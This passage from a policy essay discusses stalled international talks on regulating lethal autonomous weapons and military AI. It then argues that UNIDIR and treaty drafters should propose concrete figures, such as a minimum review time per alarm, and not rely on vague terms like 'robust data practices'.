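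Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The Convention works by consensus, so any one party could block negotiations. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) attributes the weaker outcome to Russian opposition, while activists quoted by AP also blamed the United States.

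Procedural disagreements at the conference also prevented delegates from reviewing how parties were implementing the existing convention. This failure was less prominent, but it may be more relevant to checks between states. If states can't agree to discuss compliance with rules they have already accepted, they are a long way from inspecting one another's software.

The General Assembly dealt separately with military AI beyond weapons and had agreed to hold informal exchanges on it in 2026. These fall short of the regular institutional dialogue in the road map's first step. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* describes a committee debate in which the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement insisted on human control. The United States did not think the UN was the right place to discuss superintelligence in the military domain. Supporters of international rules were looking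 ahead to the next REAIM summit, in Nairobi in April 2027.

### The case for general wording, and the reply

The Geneva outcome is good evidence that agreement may need loose terms. If delegates can't agree that an instrument should be binding, a draft that also set a maximum error rate or a minimum time per alarm would give them more to reject. In 2020, Persi Paoli and colleagues expected no single treaty on military AI in the foreseeable future. They observed that ISO technical standards began as voluntary and later became legal or commercial requirements in some countries. A vague duty to test data could likewise let later negotiators add a number.

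Fixed thresholds also become outdated. In the 1990s the United States required export licences for encryption with keys longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and a machine that tries a billion a second can go through them all in about 18 minutes. The limit already allowed only weak encryption without a licence, and it made even less sense as computers improved. A pass mark for target recognisers could likewise become too easy within a few years, or measure a kind of error that no longer matters much.

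UNIDIR has another defence for not giving a number. As a research institute it cannot bind states, so its number would have no legal force, and governments might attack the number instead of considering the proposal behind it.

Loose terms let states claim to comply without changing anything. A ministry with a short, unused data policy could announce that it follows "robust data practices". Under step 6 of the road map, governments should be open about military AI "to the extent that security allows", but the ministry keeping the secret would normally decide what security allows. Such assurances can do harm if other states believe them and become less cautious.

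The objection that numbers become outdated is a reason to revise them regularly, and Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest reviewing national directives about every five years. A five-year-old pass mark may be too lenient, but an inspector can still use it to identify systems that fail.

UNIDIR's lack of authority seems to me a reason for more precision, because its researchers don't have to win a consensus.

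A research paper can propose a minimum of 30 seconds per alarm and explain why, even though diplomats may need the word "appropriate" to finish a treaty. The model national directive in UNIDIR's 2020 study would be a suitable place for such a minimum. The parties to the Convention could draft the directive, and any state could copy it. It could leave the minimum time per alarm blank, with a worked example beside it, and each government would publish the figure it chose. A government could still choose five seconds, but other delegations could then object to that specific figure.
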